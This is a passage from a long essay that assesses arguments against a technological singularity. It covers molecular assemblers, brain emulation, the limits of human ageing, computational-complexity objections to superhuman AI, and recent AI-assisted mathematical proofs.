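Drexler himself separates what physics allows from what anyone can build yet. He compares his work to studies of spaceflight before the first satellite. In such studies, researchers choose parts whose behaviour they can predict from known physics, leave generous margins for error, and work out whether the whole machine would work. They don't predict when the first machine will be built. The National Research Council agreed that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". Drexler suggested starting with self-assembled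 molecular machines and using them to help build better ones, but he warned that uncoordinated science projects would never get to the end of this route.

The committee compared his analysis to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, and to studies of elevators that would climb into space on a cable. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. Even if the theory behind a machine is sound, a machine that nobody can yet make may or may not eventually be built.

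Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler either. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a set order in 36 hours. A bacterial ribosome adds more than ten a second. Physicists have gone further with silicon. By 2004 an Australian team could remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with a fine needle and put phosphorus atoms in chosen places. In 2025 a Sydney company that grew out of this work reported a quantum processor with eleven qubits, the basic units of quantum computing, built from phosphorus atoms in silicon. These methods control individual atoms, but they place only a few atoms of one element in a crystal already grown by another process.

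Smalley once remarked that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Drexler quoted this against him in 2003. The point about underestimating time now counts against Kurzweil, because the decade in his forecast has three years left.

### What an upload would have to copy

Kurzweil expected people to upload their brains to computers by about 2045, according to *The Singularity Is Far*. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which drew on a workshop of specialists, was the most careful early study of how to do it. In its plan, technicians would preserve a brain and slice it thinly, destroying the original, then photograph every slice and trace every cell. They would then build a computer model of the result and run it.

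Mind uploading requires more than a model that behaves like the person. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write exactly like that person, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. They call this a simulation. An emulation would reproduce the causes of behaviour inside the brain, so it could retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

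Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation that behaves like some human being from one that keeps the memories and skills of a particular person. Only the second would count as uploading anyone. They set aside the philosophical question of whether that person would survive as the copy.

They list eleven levels of detail, from a diagram of the mind's main functions down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most workshop participants thought that an emulation would need something between the fourth and sixth levels. AI Impacts (2015) reproduces the roadmap's estimates of the computing power each would take, with the earliest year it expected from the trend in supercomputers and from the slower trend in ordinary ones:

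| Level | What the model includes | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Connections and the firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also the currents and ion channels in each cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, three years after the first date in the table. No human emulation followed, because nobody had mapped a human brain's wiring. Simple models may need even less computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes at most 4 million operations a second and 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need no more, simulating 86 billion of them would take 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and 2.6 petabytes, the memory of about 9,000 of the largest AI chips. Companies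 already run clusters more than ten times that size, although moving signals between so many chips quickly enough is a separate problem.

Mind uploading assumes that a model of the brain can leave out the finest details. Engineers can emulate an old computer without modelling its electrons, because the ones and zeros do not depend on exactly where each electron goes. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, tiny disturbances grow until they change the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom call the first situation scale separation and admit that whole brain emulation is infeasible without it, so critics could make their case by showing that the brain lacks it.

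### Does the brain depend on quantum effects?

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem requires uncomputable physics in the brain. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this physics occurs in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, microtubules hold quantum superpositions, in which a system is in several states at once, and conscious moments occur when the superpositions collapse. If they are right, a model of neurons and synapses would omit the process responsible for consciousness.

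The usual reply is that contact with the surroundings destroys a superposition, a process called decoherence, and a brain is warm, wet and crowded. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain would last at most 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas a neuron takes about 10⁻³ seconds to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues objected that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superpositions. They calculated lifetimes of up to 10⁻⁴ seconds, but the theory associates conscious moments with intervals of about 0.025 seconds, 250 times longer. They suggested that ordered water and gel inside the cell might make up the difference, but nobody has shown that this happens.

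Other evidence is suggestive at most. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. Microtubules may therefore play some part in anaesthesia, but the experiment did not test whether quantum effects occur in them.

Even if Penrose is right, a machine that used the same physics as the brain might run a person's mind, unless the mind cannot be copied. Quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state, so if memories existed only in such states, no scan could capture them. Sandberg and Bostrom note that at the lowest level of emulation they consider, the limits of scanning might matter more than the limits of computing. But surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain shows no electrical activity, and the patients wake with their memories. This suggests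 that long-term memories are stored in durable physical structures, which a scan might record. The quantum objection would rule out uploading if its premises were true, but there is little evidence for them.

### From the worm to the human brain

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every connection between them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far the mapping had got by late 2025. Set against the human total, the neuron counts look like this:

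| Animal | Neurons | How many times more a human has | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 285 million | All, in about ten animals |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | 620,000 | The whole brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1,200 | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | – | One cubic millimetre, with 16,000 neurons |

The human sample is 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Images alone of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The best compression methods might shrink that 128-fold, to about 20 million terabytes.

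The cost of mapping neurons is falling. The original worm map of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and mapping a human brain $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall another 8,600-fold. It fell 165-fold in about four decades, and at that pace it would not fall far enough until the 2090s. AI could shorten this considerably, since the latest tracing methods make at least ten times fewer errors of the most important kinds. But neurons in mammals are larger and more tangled than those in fish.

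The roundworm is a better reason for caution than any of these calculations. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists mapped their wiring forty years ago, but models of the worm still reproduce just a few behaviours. A map shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly one affects another or which chemical signals change the effect. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording a living brain. They have recorded about half of the worm's neurons at once, about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, and a million neurons in a mouse, which is about 1% of the total. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to stay far behind mapping, because a living mammal's brain can't be kept under a microscope for as long as dead tissue can. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals and then applying the rules to large ones.

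A model of the fruit fly's whole brain, built from its connectome with very simple neurons, correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. This is some evidence for scale separation, at least for simple behaviour. However, the model does not learn or form memories as a fly does, and no model of any animal scores well on all the features that Zanichelli and colleagues rated. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A larger effort would speed up progress, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to achieve emulation by 2045.

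### Escape velocity and the dispute over SENS

Some gerontologists think medicine could add at most a modest amount, say 30%, to the human lifespan. Aubrey de Grey (2004) disagreed in *Escape Velocity*, arguing that the first therapies do not have to work perfectly, because anyone who gains twenty years from them may live to receive better ones.

Suppose a 60-year-old has 25 years left, and medicine adds v years to that figure every year. The person's time runs out after

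25 / (1 − v)

years. That is 36 years if v is 0.3 and 250 years if v is 0.9. If v reaches 1, it never runs out. De Grey has said that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably already alive, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). The number is less strange than it looks. If people kept a young adult's yearly risk of dying, roughly 1 in 2,000 in a rich country, 61% of them would reach 1,000. The whole question is whether medicine can stop that risk from rising with age. As a forecast, though, the claim is almost useless, because nobody now living can confirm it before the 2900s.

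De Grey's programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), sorts the damage of ageing into seven kinds, such as lost cells and waste that builds up inside cells. He proposed repairing each kind from time to time, without first fully understanding how it arises. In 2005, 28 researchers replied that none of his therapies had ever extended the life of any organism. This showed that SENS was unproven, but not that it was wrong. *Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then helped to offer $20,000 to anyone who could show that SENS was unworthy of serious debate. The judges decided in 2006 that no entrant had done so, but they did not endorse SENS either.

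### Does any law require ageing?

A living body can repair itself for as long as it has energy and working repair machinery, despite the occasional objection that the second law of thermodynamics makes ageing inevitable. The law requires disorder to increase only in isolated systems, and a body takes in food and gives off heat and waste. The small freshwater animal *Hydra* shows no sign of a rising death rate with age in the laboratory.

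In 2017 the biologists Paul Nelson and Joanna Masel published a mathematical model of competition between the body's cells, and concluded that no multicellular animal can escape ageing. Over time some cells become sluggish, and others multiply too freely and may cause cancer. Removing the sluggish cells gives the fast-multiplying ones room to spread, while stopping the competition lets the sluggish ones accumulate.

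Their argument may well explain why evolution has not abolished ageing in mammals. It is weaker against medicine, because doctors are not limited to letting a body's own cells compete and could add new cells with undamaged DNA from outside. Replacing enough of the brain without losing the person would be extremely hard, but for reasons outside the theorem.

Other objections give a specific limit to human lifespan. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* cites a calculation that blood markers of ageing would go out of control at 120 to 150 years even in ideal conditions. The longest recorded life is 122 years. Both figures describe people without treatment for ageing. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) points out that restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin all extend the maximum lifespan of laboratory animals. Animals therefore have no fixed limit, though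 gains in mice may not carry over to people.

### What the 2024 paper on life expectancy showed

S. Jay Olshansky, a public-health researcher, predicted in 1990 that life expectancy was very unlikely to pass 85. In 2024 he and three colleagues tested that view in a paper whose title called radical life extension implausible in the twenty-first century. They defined "radical" as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per calendar year, about the twentieth-century rate.

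Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* describes a study of death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries where people live longest. Gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, the researchers expected only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. They also calculated that if radical life extension continued in Japan, 6% of women there would live to 150.

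Each further year of life expectancy is also hard to gain. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, death rates from all causes would have to fall by 20.3% to raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, and by 9.5% to raise men's from 82 to 83. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most major causes of death.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, also found signs of a slowdown when they applied six forecasting methods to people grouped by birth year in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year between 1900 and 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, the six methods forecast gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. On the old trend, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average,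 but none of the methods forecast that any group would reach that average.

In Switzerland, which Andrade and colleagues examined in detail, mortality trends in children under five accounted for 54% of the slowdown in life expectancy gains, and trends in people over 60 for only 5%. Earlier generations gained many years because far fewer babies died, and hardly any rich country has many infant deaths left to prevent. This is excellent evidence against extending the old trend, but almost no evidence about what would happen if a drug slowed ageing in 70-year-olds.

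Olshansky's claim allows for this. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, he calls a large gain unlikely "if aging itself remains the same". His paper makes a similar exception and adds that the limits "are not brick walls for longevity". He specifies an event, a test, a date (2100) and a condition, but no probability. It is a good thesis, based on trends rather than a law of nature.

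Most of the replies accept the paper's data but dispute its title. De Grey agreed that lives would not get much longer without breakthroughs against ageing, but objected that the paper gave no reason to call such breakthroughs implausible. The biologist William Mair told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), that nobody had deployed a treatment to slow ageing between 1990 and 2019. Data from those years therefore cannot show whether one would work. In a commentary summarised by the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues* (2024), two demographers also thought further progress would be hard, but wanted forecasters to keep considering optimistic scenarios.

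In 2000 Olshansky made a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who thought that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. Austad says the 2024 paper changes nothing, because both men agreed from the start that he could win only if someone learned to slow ageing. Nobody now living has a verified birth date before 1909, so nobody can turn 150 before 2059, however soon a treatment is found.

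### The first attempt to make human cells younger

In April 2026 a doctor in California injected an experimental gene therapy called ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. The therapy carries three genes that can return cells to a more youthful state without turning them into stem cells. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that the patient can switch the genes on by taking an antibiotic and off by stopping it. In mice, the same three genes had regrown damaged nerves and restored some sight.

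The trial will treat up to twelve people with glaucoma, may last five years, and mainly tests safety. The main fear is that reprogrammed cells will become cancerous. Life Biosciences, the company running it, told Ledford that it is not currently attempting whole-body rejuvenation. Even complete success would show only that doctors can repair one kind of cell in one organ, and researchers would still have to extend the treatment to the heart, the brain and the rest of the body.

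Money is less of an obstacle than it was when de Grey began. Altos Labs, another company working on rejuvenation, started in 2022 with $3 billion, according to National Geographic. But even with ample funding, researchers may need decades to show that a treatment adds ten healthy years to the lives of 60-year-olds, unless they find a measure of biological age that reliably predicts those extra years.

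### Impossible, unproven or late?

Molecular assemblers are unproven. The arguments that physics forbids them fail, but Drexler and his supporters have so far produced only calculations, not a working assembler. An arm that reliably built a dozen different structures from simple molecules would answer much of Smalley's last objection. If the 2020s end without one, Kurzweil's forecast will also be late.

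Forecasts of mind uploading are mainly mistimed. Emulating a human brain is physically possible unless the brain lacks scale separation (a level of detail below which the finer workings can be ignored) or stores memories in quantum states. But the necessary data are so far away that 2045 looks very optimistic. A faithful emulation of a worm, including its memories, would justify an earlier date. If researchers still can't emulate the worm's 302 neurons after another few decades, there will be more reason to take seriously the objection that uploading is impossible.

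No one has shown that ageing can be ended, and Olshansky is probably right that ordinary medicine will not end it. Slower ageing is a more modest forecast with much better support, because researchers have already slowed ageing in several animals. We would learn more about ageing over the rest of the century from the first large human trial of a treatment to delay several diseases of old age at once than from another thirty years of life tables.

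## Arguments that the problem is computationally intractable

Other critics appeal to mathematics instead of physics. They argue that a superhuman machine, or the people trying to build one, would face problems that take too many steps for any computer to finish. If they are right, better chips and more power stations would hardly help.

### What makes a problem hard

A problem's complexity is how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed group takes about 45,000 look-ups, one for each pair. But three billion users can form more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

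Mathematicians call a method quick if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose answers it can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a quick method, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

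The table shows the largest problem a computer can solve in 10¹⁸ steps and in a million times as many. The supercomputer Frontier performs 10¹⁸ steps in about a second.

| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10²⁴ steps |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 79 |
| n! (1 × 2 × … × n) | 19 | 24 |

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every method for an NP-hard problem is slow on some inputs, but a method may still be quick on all the inputs that anyone cares about.

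Some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that determining whether a given program will ever stop is one such problem.

### Walsh's two limits

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, and two of his reasons concern limits of this kind.

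One argument is that some problems get harder so quickly with size that even exponential gains in computing speed help little. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and computers double in speed every year, the largest n they can handle in a fixed time grows by only one a year. If it takes n! steps, twenty years of doubling could raise that n only from 19 to 24. Faster computers also cannot make an undecidable problem decidable.

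Walsh admits that much of complexity theory is about worst cases, while AI mostly relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. He answers that heuristics have limits too, so even a superhuman machine will fail to solve some problems well. That is true, but it weakens the forecast only if designing better AI is one of those problems, and he gives no argument that it is.

Walsh's other reason is that intelligence may have inherent limits that emerge from its complexity. He compares them to Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships per person, inferred from the link between brain size and group size in primates. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near such a limit, and little reason to think that the limit is far above it. His argument therefore leaves open whether machines could exceed human intelligence by a factor of two or a factor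 of a million. Dunbar's number is also a poor model for machines, because it depends on brain size and engineers can build larger computers.

### Naam's calculation

The fastest approximate methods in computational chemistry take about N² steps for a system of size N. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer with a background in computing, considered what would happen if the difficulty of designing intelligence grew at the same rate. In the original version of his essay, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

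The 70% follows if a designer of intelligence I can supply I units of effort and a design of intelligence D takes D² units. An AI of intelligence 2 can then design one of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is 71% of 2. But under the same rule, a team of intelligence 1 can design something of intelligence 1 at most, so it could never have built the AI.

The updated version, Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, gives different figures. The AI's successor is 40% more intelligent than the AI, the next is 19% more intelligent than that, and the series levels off at twice the first AI's intelligence. These numbers follow if every designer gets as much time as the original team had. The team built an AI of intelligence 2, which took 4 units of work, so it must have worked for four periods. In four periods the AI can do 8 units, enough to build a machine of intelligence √8, or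 2.83. That machine can do 11.3 units and build one of intelligence 3.36. The sequence approaches 4, because a machine of intelligence 4 can do 16 units, which is only enough to build its equal.

Besides the square, the ceiling depends on the assumptions that each machine designs its successor from scratch and that it works alone for a fixed time. In the second row below, each machine keeps the existing design and only has to improve it. In the third, Naam's rule still applies, but two copies of the first AI work together, then four copies of its successor, then eight, and so on.

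| Assumption | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, one designer | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Builds on the existing design | 2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| From scratch, copies double each time | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

In the second row, intelligence rises steadily without a ceiling but doesn't explode. In the third, it doubles every generation if the copies' efforts add up and somebody supplies the computers. In a follow-up post that Gwern also quotes, Naam says the models leave out new hardware added over time. Gwern objects to this fixed supply of computing and points out that an AI could make a successor 100% as intelligent as itself by copying its own files.

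Even the ceiling in Naam's calculation, an intelligence of 4, is four times the intelligence of the entire team that built the first AI. Naam believes digital minds are possible, so his calculation is an objection to the speed of a takeoff. Nobody has measured whether the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of that intelligence, the cube, or more slowly than either.

### A proof that learning is intractable

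In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a much stronger claim. They said they had formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and concluded that any AI built in the near future would be "at best" a decoy.

One proof concerns an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program of limited length that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. The proof constructs sets of examples that encode an NP-hard puzzle. If the puzzle has a solution, a short program fits the examples perfectly, and if it has none, no short program beats chance. A quick learning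 method that always succeeded where success was possible could therefore be used to solve the puzzle quickly. Assuming that no quick method can do that, even with the help of random choices, no such learning method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified a gap in this argument. The argument's informal part is about examples of human behaviour, but its proof requires that the examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof therefore shows that no quick method can learn every such distribution, but leaves open whether one can learn human behaviour. Similarly, nobody knows a quick method for solving sudokus of every size, but people solve the ones in newspapers.

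To close the gap, someone would have to describe mathematically what sets human behaviour apart from other data and then prove that such data are hard to learn. Guerzhoy thinks there are fundamental barriers to such proofs. He does not claim the opposite result, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that behave like people, so a "decoy" that reasoned quite differently could still design better computers.

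Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject AGI on broader grounds. They hold that human intelligence arises from complex systems that no model can capture, with or without a computer, and they dispute the principle Deutsch relies on, that a computer can emulate any physical object. They also attribute rising test scores partly to test questions leaking into the training data. Such leaks are a real problem for benchmarks, but they can't explain a proof of something that nobody had proved before. Their main argument doesn't apply to mathematics, because it concerns open-ended environments, where the past is an unreliable guide. But people don't have an exact model of the world either, and a machine needs only a better model than theirs to outperform them.

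### Gödel's theorem

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem develops one that the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961. Step by step, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose that everything a mathematician can prove follows from some fixed set of formal rules, F.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G".
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.
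4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can do something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Most logicians reject the fourth step. The mathematician can see only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But here F describes all of that person's mathematical reasoning, which nobody has written down, and mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves.

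People can't simply see that a set of rules is consistent, even when the rules are far simpler than any description of a human brain. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, has rules this simple, yet *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions past bugs in Lean's core that allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Programmers have to find such errors by hard work, as a machine would.

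The argument also proves less than its supporters need. Even if every machine has one true statement that it can't prove and a person can, the machine may still be better at all other mathematics. It may also be better at engineering, since designing a chip, for example, has never required proving a Gödel statement.

### Why a hard problem may not protect anyone

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern reconstructs the general argument behind such objections, and he thinks each step is doubtful or false. The argument is that most tasks that require intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so even the best machine can solve only slightly larger problems than people can. On this argument, solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards, which have only small consequences in the long run.

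Typical cases of NP-hard problems are often much easier than the worst ones. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard, but mathematicians have found the exact answer for a list of 85,900 cities. Satisfiability, also NP-hard, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false meets a list of logical conditions. Gwern cites a planning program that has solved cases with more than a million variables and 140 million conditions. Fortnow, in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), observes that a proof that a problem is this hard was once a reason to give up, and is now a starting point for trying other approaches.

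An approximate answer is often good enough. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, researchers have found a route that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible one. A delivery company would gain very little from closing that gap.

Small advantages can also decide a contest. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the best program of 2016 would score 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and, ignoring draws, would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess and Go, extended to boards of any size, are at least as hard as the problems in NP, but that has not helped human players. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technologist, once cited mathematics as work that complexity would keep safe for people. Gwern replies that Myhrvold's argument mentions chess and Go, which machines had already mastered.

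Finally, complexity theory ignores constant factors, so it treats two methods that both take about n² steps as equally good even if one runs a thousand times faster. This reply is weaker than the others for exponential problems, because a thousandfold increase in speed multiplies the largest solvable n by about 32 when a problem takes n² steps but adds only about 10 when it takes 2ⁿ.

Constants can also make a theoretical breakthrough useless. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found a new method for satisfiability that is faster in theory than experts had believed possible. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method is plain trial and error for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a size no computer could store.

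Regardless of these replies, a limit that applies equally to people and machines cannot keep people ahead. Gwern quotes an older remark by Aaronson that robots would not need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, but would only need better heuristics than ours.

### What AI systems proved in October and November 2026

Finding proofs is a hard problem. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) recalls a joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven Millennium Prizes, worth a million dollars each, because a fast method for solving NP problems could also find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. If computational hardness protected any profession from automation, it should have protected mathematicians.

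On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported that three computer scientists had rushed to publish a milestone result of their own first. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the proof of the conjecture makes many optimisation problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does. For example, suppose you want to divide a network's members into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing 88% on every network is now known to be NP-hard. This strengthens Walsh's point about the limits of heuristics.

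Later that month, OpenAI's model used the method that Szeider examined to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which many researchers had assumed since 1999. The hypothesis states that satisfiability with three variables per condition (3-SAT) takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed constant above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, found by an internal research model, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler one within a month. Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. But it is a good example of the risk in basing an impossibility argument on an unproved assumption about hardness.

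In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a smooth estimate by much more than √n. According to Aaronson, the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. VP ≠ VNP concerns two numbers calculated from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With a hundred rows, calculating the determinant takes about 330,000 multiplications, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows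 as a fixed power of the number of rows.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by Fortnow, explains Anthropic's lower bound, which is 2 raised to an unspecified multiple of (log n)^(4/3). If that multiple is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, a table with a million rows needs at least 2⁵⁴ operations, which is fewer than n³. The theorem is a landmark, but its bound can still be small at any size that arises in practice, even though it eventually outgrows every power of n.

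These theorems about hardness are as permanent as any in mathematics. The machines that proved two of them were working on a problem that is hard in the worst case, yet they succeeded where people had failed for decades. But Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that the model behind the October release solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, and P versus NP is still open. Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", while Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), feels that one is "not far". Aaronson, who has abandoned his old doubts about the timing of AI, has the better recent record, but neither man has a method for predicting when a proof will come.

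### From theorems to self-improvement

The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that complexity does not limit machines to human level, at least in mathematics. They are not evidence that self-improvement can go on without limit, and one of them establishes a limit on the machines' own software. Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. OpenAI's model found a method that takes about n^2.25, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. For tables with 10,000 rows, the new method takes a thousand times fewer steps if we ignore constants, but in practice the constants may cancel the whole gain. A machine that rewrites its own software could make that improvement only once. After that, it would have to find ways to do fewer matrix multiplications.

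Undecidability is another limit. Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it does what its designer wants. An AI system therefore can't have a perfect general test for its successors. Human engineers have never had one either, so they write programs they can understand, or run them and see what happens.

Designing AI differs most from proving theorems in how results are tested. When a model produces a formal proof, the proof checker Lean can confirm it without a new experiment, so the model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Nobody has a comparable checker for AI designs. A human or AI researcher with a promising design usually has to train a model to find out whether it is better.

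## Arguments that it is possible but slow and hard

One reason to expect slow progress, even if no theorem or physical law prevents a singularity, is that testing a model's design requires training the model. Critics have proposed several other reasons. Some would mean that superhuman AI is centuries away, while others would mean that it could arrive soon but would change the world only gradually.

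### Unsolved problems along the way

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life on the singularity. The most important was that "vastly easier prerequisite questions" were still unanswered. He had learned to think this way from complexity theory. Researchers there can state a problem perfectly and have no idea how to solve it, so they look for an easier problem that they would have to solve first anyway. His experience of AI research supported this view. At university he had programmed robots to play football, which taught him much more about passing a ball than about intelligence. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

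Another of Aaronson's reasons was that people might discover on the way to a distant goal that it was the wrong goal. He also thought that enough clever people were already studying the singularity, which is a reason to work on something else but not evidence about when it would happen. His last reason was the Doomsday argument. Suppose civilisations typically double their population every generation until they collapse. Slightly more than half of all the people who ever live in such a civilisation then belong to its last generation, so people who know only that they live in one should suspect that its end is near. Aaronson treated this only as a check on optimism. The argument lowers the probability that a singularity ever happens, whereas unsolved prerequisites only delay it.

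Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson had mistaken ignorance for knowledge. He argued that people know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, so they can be fairly sure there is no clever shortcut, but that nobody understood intelligence well enough to say the same about AI.

Aaronson had already conceded much of this. He wrote that the greatest mathematicians could not have said how far they were from proving Fermat's Last Theorem. That kind of uncertainty is a good reason to refuse to name any date, including one centuries away. Suppose someone doesn't know even the order of magnitude, so they give equal chances to 5–50 years, 50–500 years and 500–5,000 years, and spread the probability within each range evenly on a logarithmic scale. Their median is about 160 years, so they would think AI is probably more than a century away, but they would also give it a one-in-three chance of arriving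 within 50 years.

In *Aaronson on Singularity*, Robin Hanson agreed that AI written by hand was far off, but he expected people to copy a brain first, probably "within a half century or so". Copying a brain also has difficult prerequisites, as the failure to emulate a worm shows, but they differ from those for writing AI by hand. An unsolved problem delays AI only if every route to AI requires solving it, and it would rule AI out only if it had no solution. Aaronson didn't claim that any of the problems he raised were unsolvable.

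### The complexity brake

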